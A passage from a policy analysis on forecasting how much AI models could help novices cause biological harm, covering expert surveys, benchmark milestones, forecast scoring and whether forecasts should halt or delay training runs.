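Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

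The forecasts also moved closer together, although they could still be wrong. The forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the result, so the survey can't separate their effects. An earlier tournament suggests that discussion may not be enough to produce agreement. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that biorisk experts still gave more than twice the superforecasters' probability of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years, after both groups had been able to compare forecasts and argue. Only seven of those experts completed the final survey, so this evidence is thin too.

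The forecasters raised their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of the model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. They raised it to 1.3% when asked to imagine that 50% of the model group succeeded. Fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled their estimate of the real-world risk, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

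The panel's forecasts for real repeats were low, with a median for the model group of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, the 2030 figure would be an uplift of about 1.7, below a trigger of 1.78. The panel may have overcorrected. If better advice had doubled the share completing all three tasks, as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest it might have for DNA assembly, the model group would have reached about 10%, close to the panel's 2030 forecast.

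### When models would match the virologists

Respondents in the institute's earlier study made the opposite error. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median respondent expected that no model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark about failed experiments, until after 2030.

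TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. In April 2025, SecureBio's tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team, a milestone that most respondents had placed more than five years away. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that models had probably met a second milestone, on long written questions about biological risk.

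The respondents' median forecast for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached the first milestone of matching the virologists. Based on that forecast, a rule to halt training at 1% would have required a halt in April 2025.

Yet the later panel also started at 0.3%, even though Parry and colleagues surveyed it months after o3 had met the condition. The two panels may have had different members, and AI companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. Even so, the comparison is a reason to doubt that people can predict how an event would change their views. The institute told TIME that it planned to re-survey the original experts, which would be a cleaner test.

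### Errors in opposite directions

Forecasting uplift before training requires predicting how capable the model will be and how much a model that capable will help people. The record suggests that forecasters underestimate how fast models improve and overestimate how much they help people. There has been only one good test of each kind of prediction, so it is unclear how stable either bias is.

The two errors need not cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel in early 2025 gave a 5% chance that a model would match the virologists that year, and a 60% chance that such a model would at least double a beginner's odds in the laboratory, for a combined chance of 3%. By the autumn, a model had matched the virologists, and Active Site's pooled result implies roughly a 14% chance that the true uplift was 2 or more. The combined forecast was therefore almost five times too low, even though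 the uplift forecast was about four times too high. A panel that had learned only from the virology test would have made the reverse mistake, expecting dangerous uplift in 2025 and halting training for models that gave modest help.

A rule should therefore require forecasters to record the two judgments separately, so that researchers can correct each based on its own track record. More information about the planned training run improves the first judgment only slightly, because individual abilities can appear suddenly and better methods change what developers can achieve with a given budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if algorithms keep improving at the upper end of current estimates, developers could reach the same capabilities in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computing power.

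### The evidence behind AI forecasts

Forecasters mostly extend trends, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined whether the public record supports doing so. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Forecasting a model's ability from a planned computing budget requires both estimates of training compute and time horizons from METR, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems have both. Companies had published no usable compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample, and METR had measured none of the 35 open ones.

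The tests used to measure progress also change. METR replaced the first version of its time horizon with a second, and Costa compared seven systems on both. On the fitted line, a doubling on the old scale corresponds to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, so a forecaster who joined the two series would see progress accelerate partly because the test had changed. Of the 71 quantitative results, 52 came from this METR programme and share tasks and methods, so a flaw in these would affect most of the record.

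Costa worked alone, chose the sample by hand and did not examine biology. Companies also hold private records, which may be much fuller. But the record for human uplift is even thinner, since Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine ratios. Costa doesn't conclude that people should stop forecasting. A usable forecast should specify its target, the version of the test, the model's tools and computing budget, the data linking the predictor to the outcome, and how far its sources depend on one another. It should also include a plan, fixed in advance, for checking it against results. A halt rule could reject any forecast that lacks these.

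### Developers' own forecasts

The developer knows more about a planned model than any outside panel. The EU's Code of Practice and the STREAM reporting standard already call for such predictions from developers.

Forecasts like these are useful for a halt rule only if they can be checked against results. Righetti notes that in 2025 OpenAI warned its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The warning gave companies and governments a reason to prepare, but it included no date or amount of uplift. Active Site found modest uplift with a wide uncertainty interval, which neither confirms nor refutes the warning.

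A scoreable forecast would specify the planned model, a trial protocol, a level of uplift and the probability of reaching that level, and the developer would give it to a regulator before training. After the trial, the regulator could grade the forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 30% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

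A developer would have a strong incentive to forecast low risk and accept a bad accuracy score later, because a high forecast could cancel a training run worth billions. It would be safer to require the developer to share its plans and past results confidentially with outside forecasters and have them estimate the risk.

### Halting on a forecast alone

The argument for halting on a forecast alone is that all other evidence requires a model that already exists, and someone could steal that model if it turned out to be dangerous. If the harm is large enough, even a moderate probability of it justifies stopping. The argument is strongest when one more training run could take uplift from harmless to dangerous.

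However, a forecast that halts a training run can never be scored, because the model will not exist. Researchers could score only forecasts that fell below the trigger and forecasts of trials on existing models. If events that a panel calls 10% likely really happened 20% of the time, researchers would need about 85 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of noticing. Five companies that each finished four models a year would take more than four years to produce that many.

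The political objection is that no state would give up a valuable model because a panel thought it might be dangerous. Its rivals would reasonably ask who chose the panel, because virologists and superforecasters gave such different answers about the same trial. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments base security measures mainly on models' demonstrated capabilities, without waiting for widespread use. That trigger is earlier than those in most regulation, but it still comes after training.

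The draft treaties in the earlier section on next-run halts partly address this. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP also rests on a prediction about unbuilt models, but an inspector can verify computing power. States might therefore accept a forecast written as a fixed limit for everyone, even if they would refuse one that a panel revised before each run. However, a fixed limit would be slow to reflect new evidence, and it would halt many harmless models along with the dangerous ones.

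### Using a forecast to start a trial early

A more modest use of a forecast is to help a company decide when the slower evidence has to be ready. In the earlier example, a company finishes model A at the end of January and starts training B in March, so an eight-month trial of A produces results only after B is finished. Suppose that in the previous October a panel gives a 30% chance that A's uplift will reach the trigger level. The company then prepares the trial while A is still in training, and the main result arrives at the end of April. If the company also uses the forecast to postpone B's start from March to May, it has the result before B's training begins.

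A wrong forecast in this scheme causes a two-month delay, so the probability that triggers the delay can be much lower. If a year's halt costs $20 billion, two months cost about $3.3 billion. Against Righetti's $100 billion a year, that would justify a delay at a probability of about 3%, provided that a bad trial result would stop B. A trigger that low might postpone most large runs, which would make the continue default close to the wait default.

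Starting the trial without delaying B costs even less. A trial like Active Site's is so cheap compared with a delay that almost any probability of dangerous uplift would justify one. The main limit is the number of people who can run trials, so forecasts could determine which models the few available teams test. Forecasters would only need to rank the models correctly. A panel that overestimated every model's uplift by the same factor would still choose the right models to test, but using its forecasts to halt training could stop a safe run.
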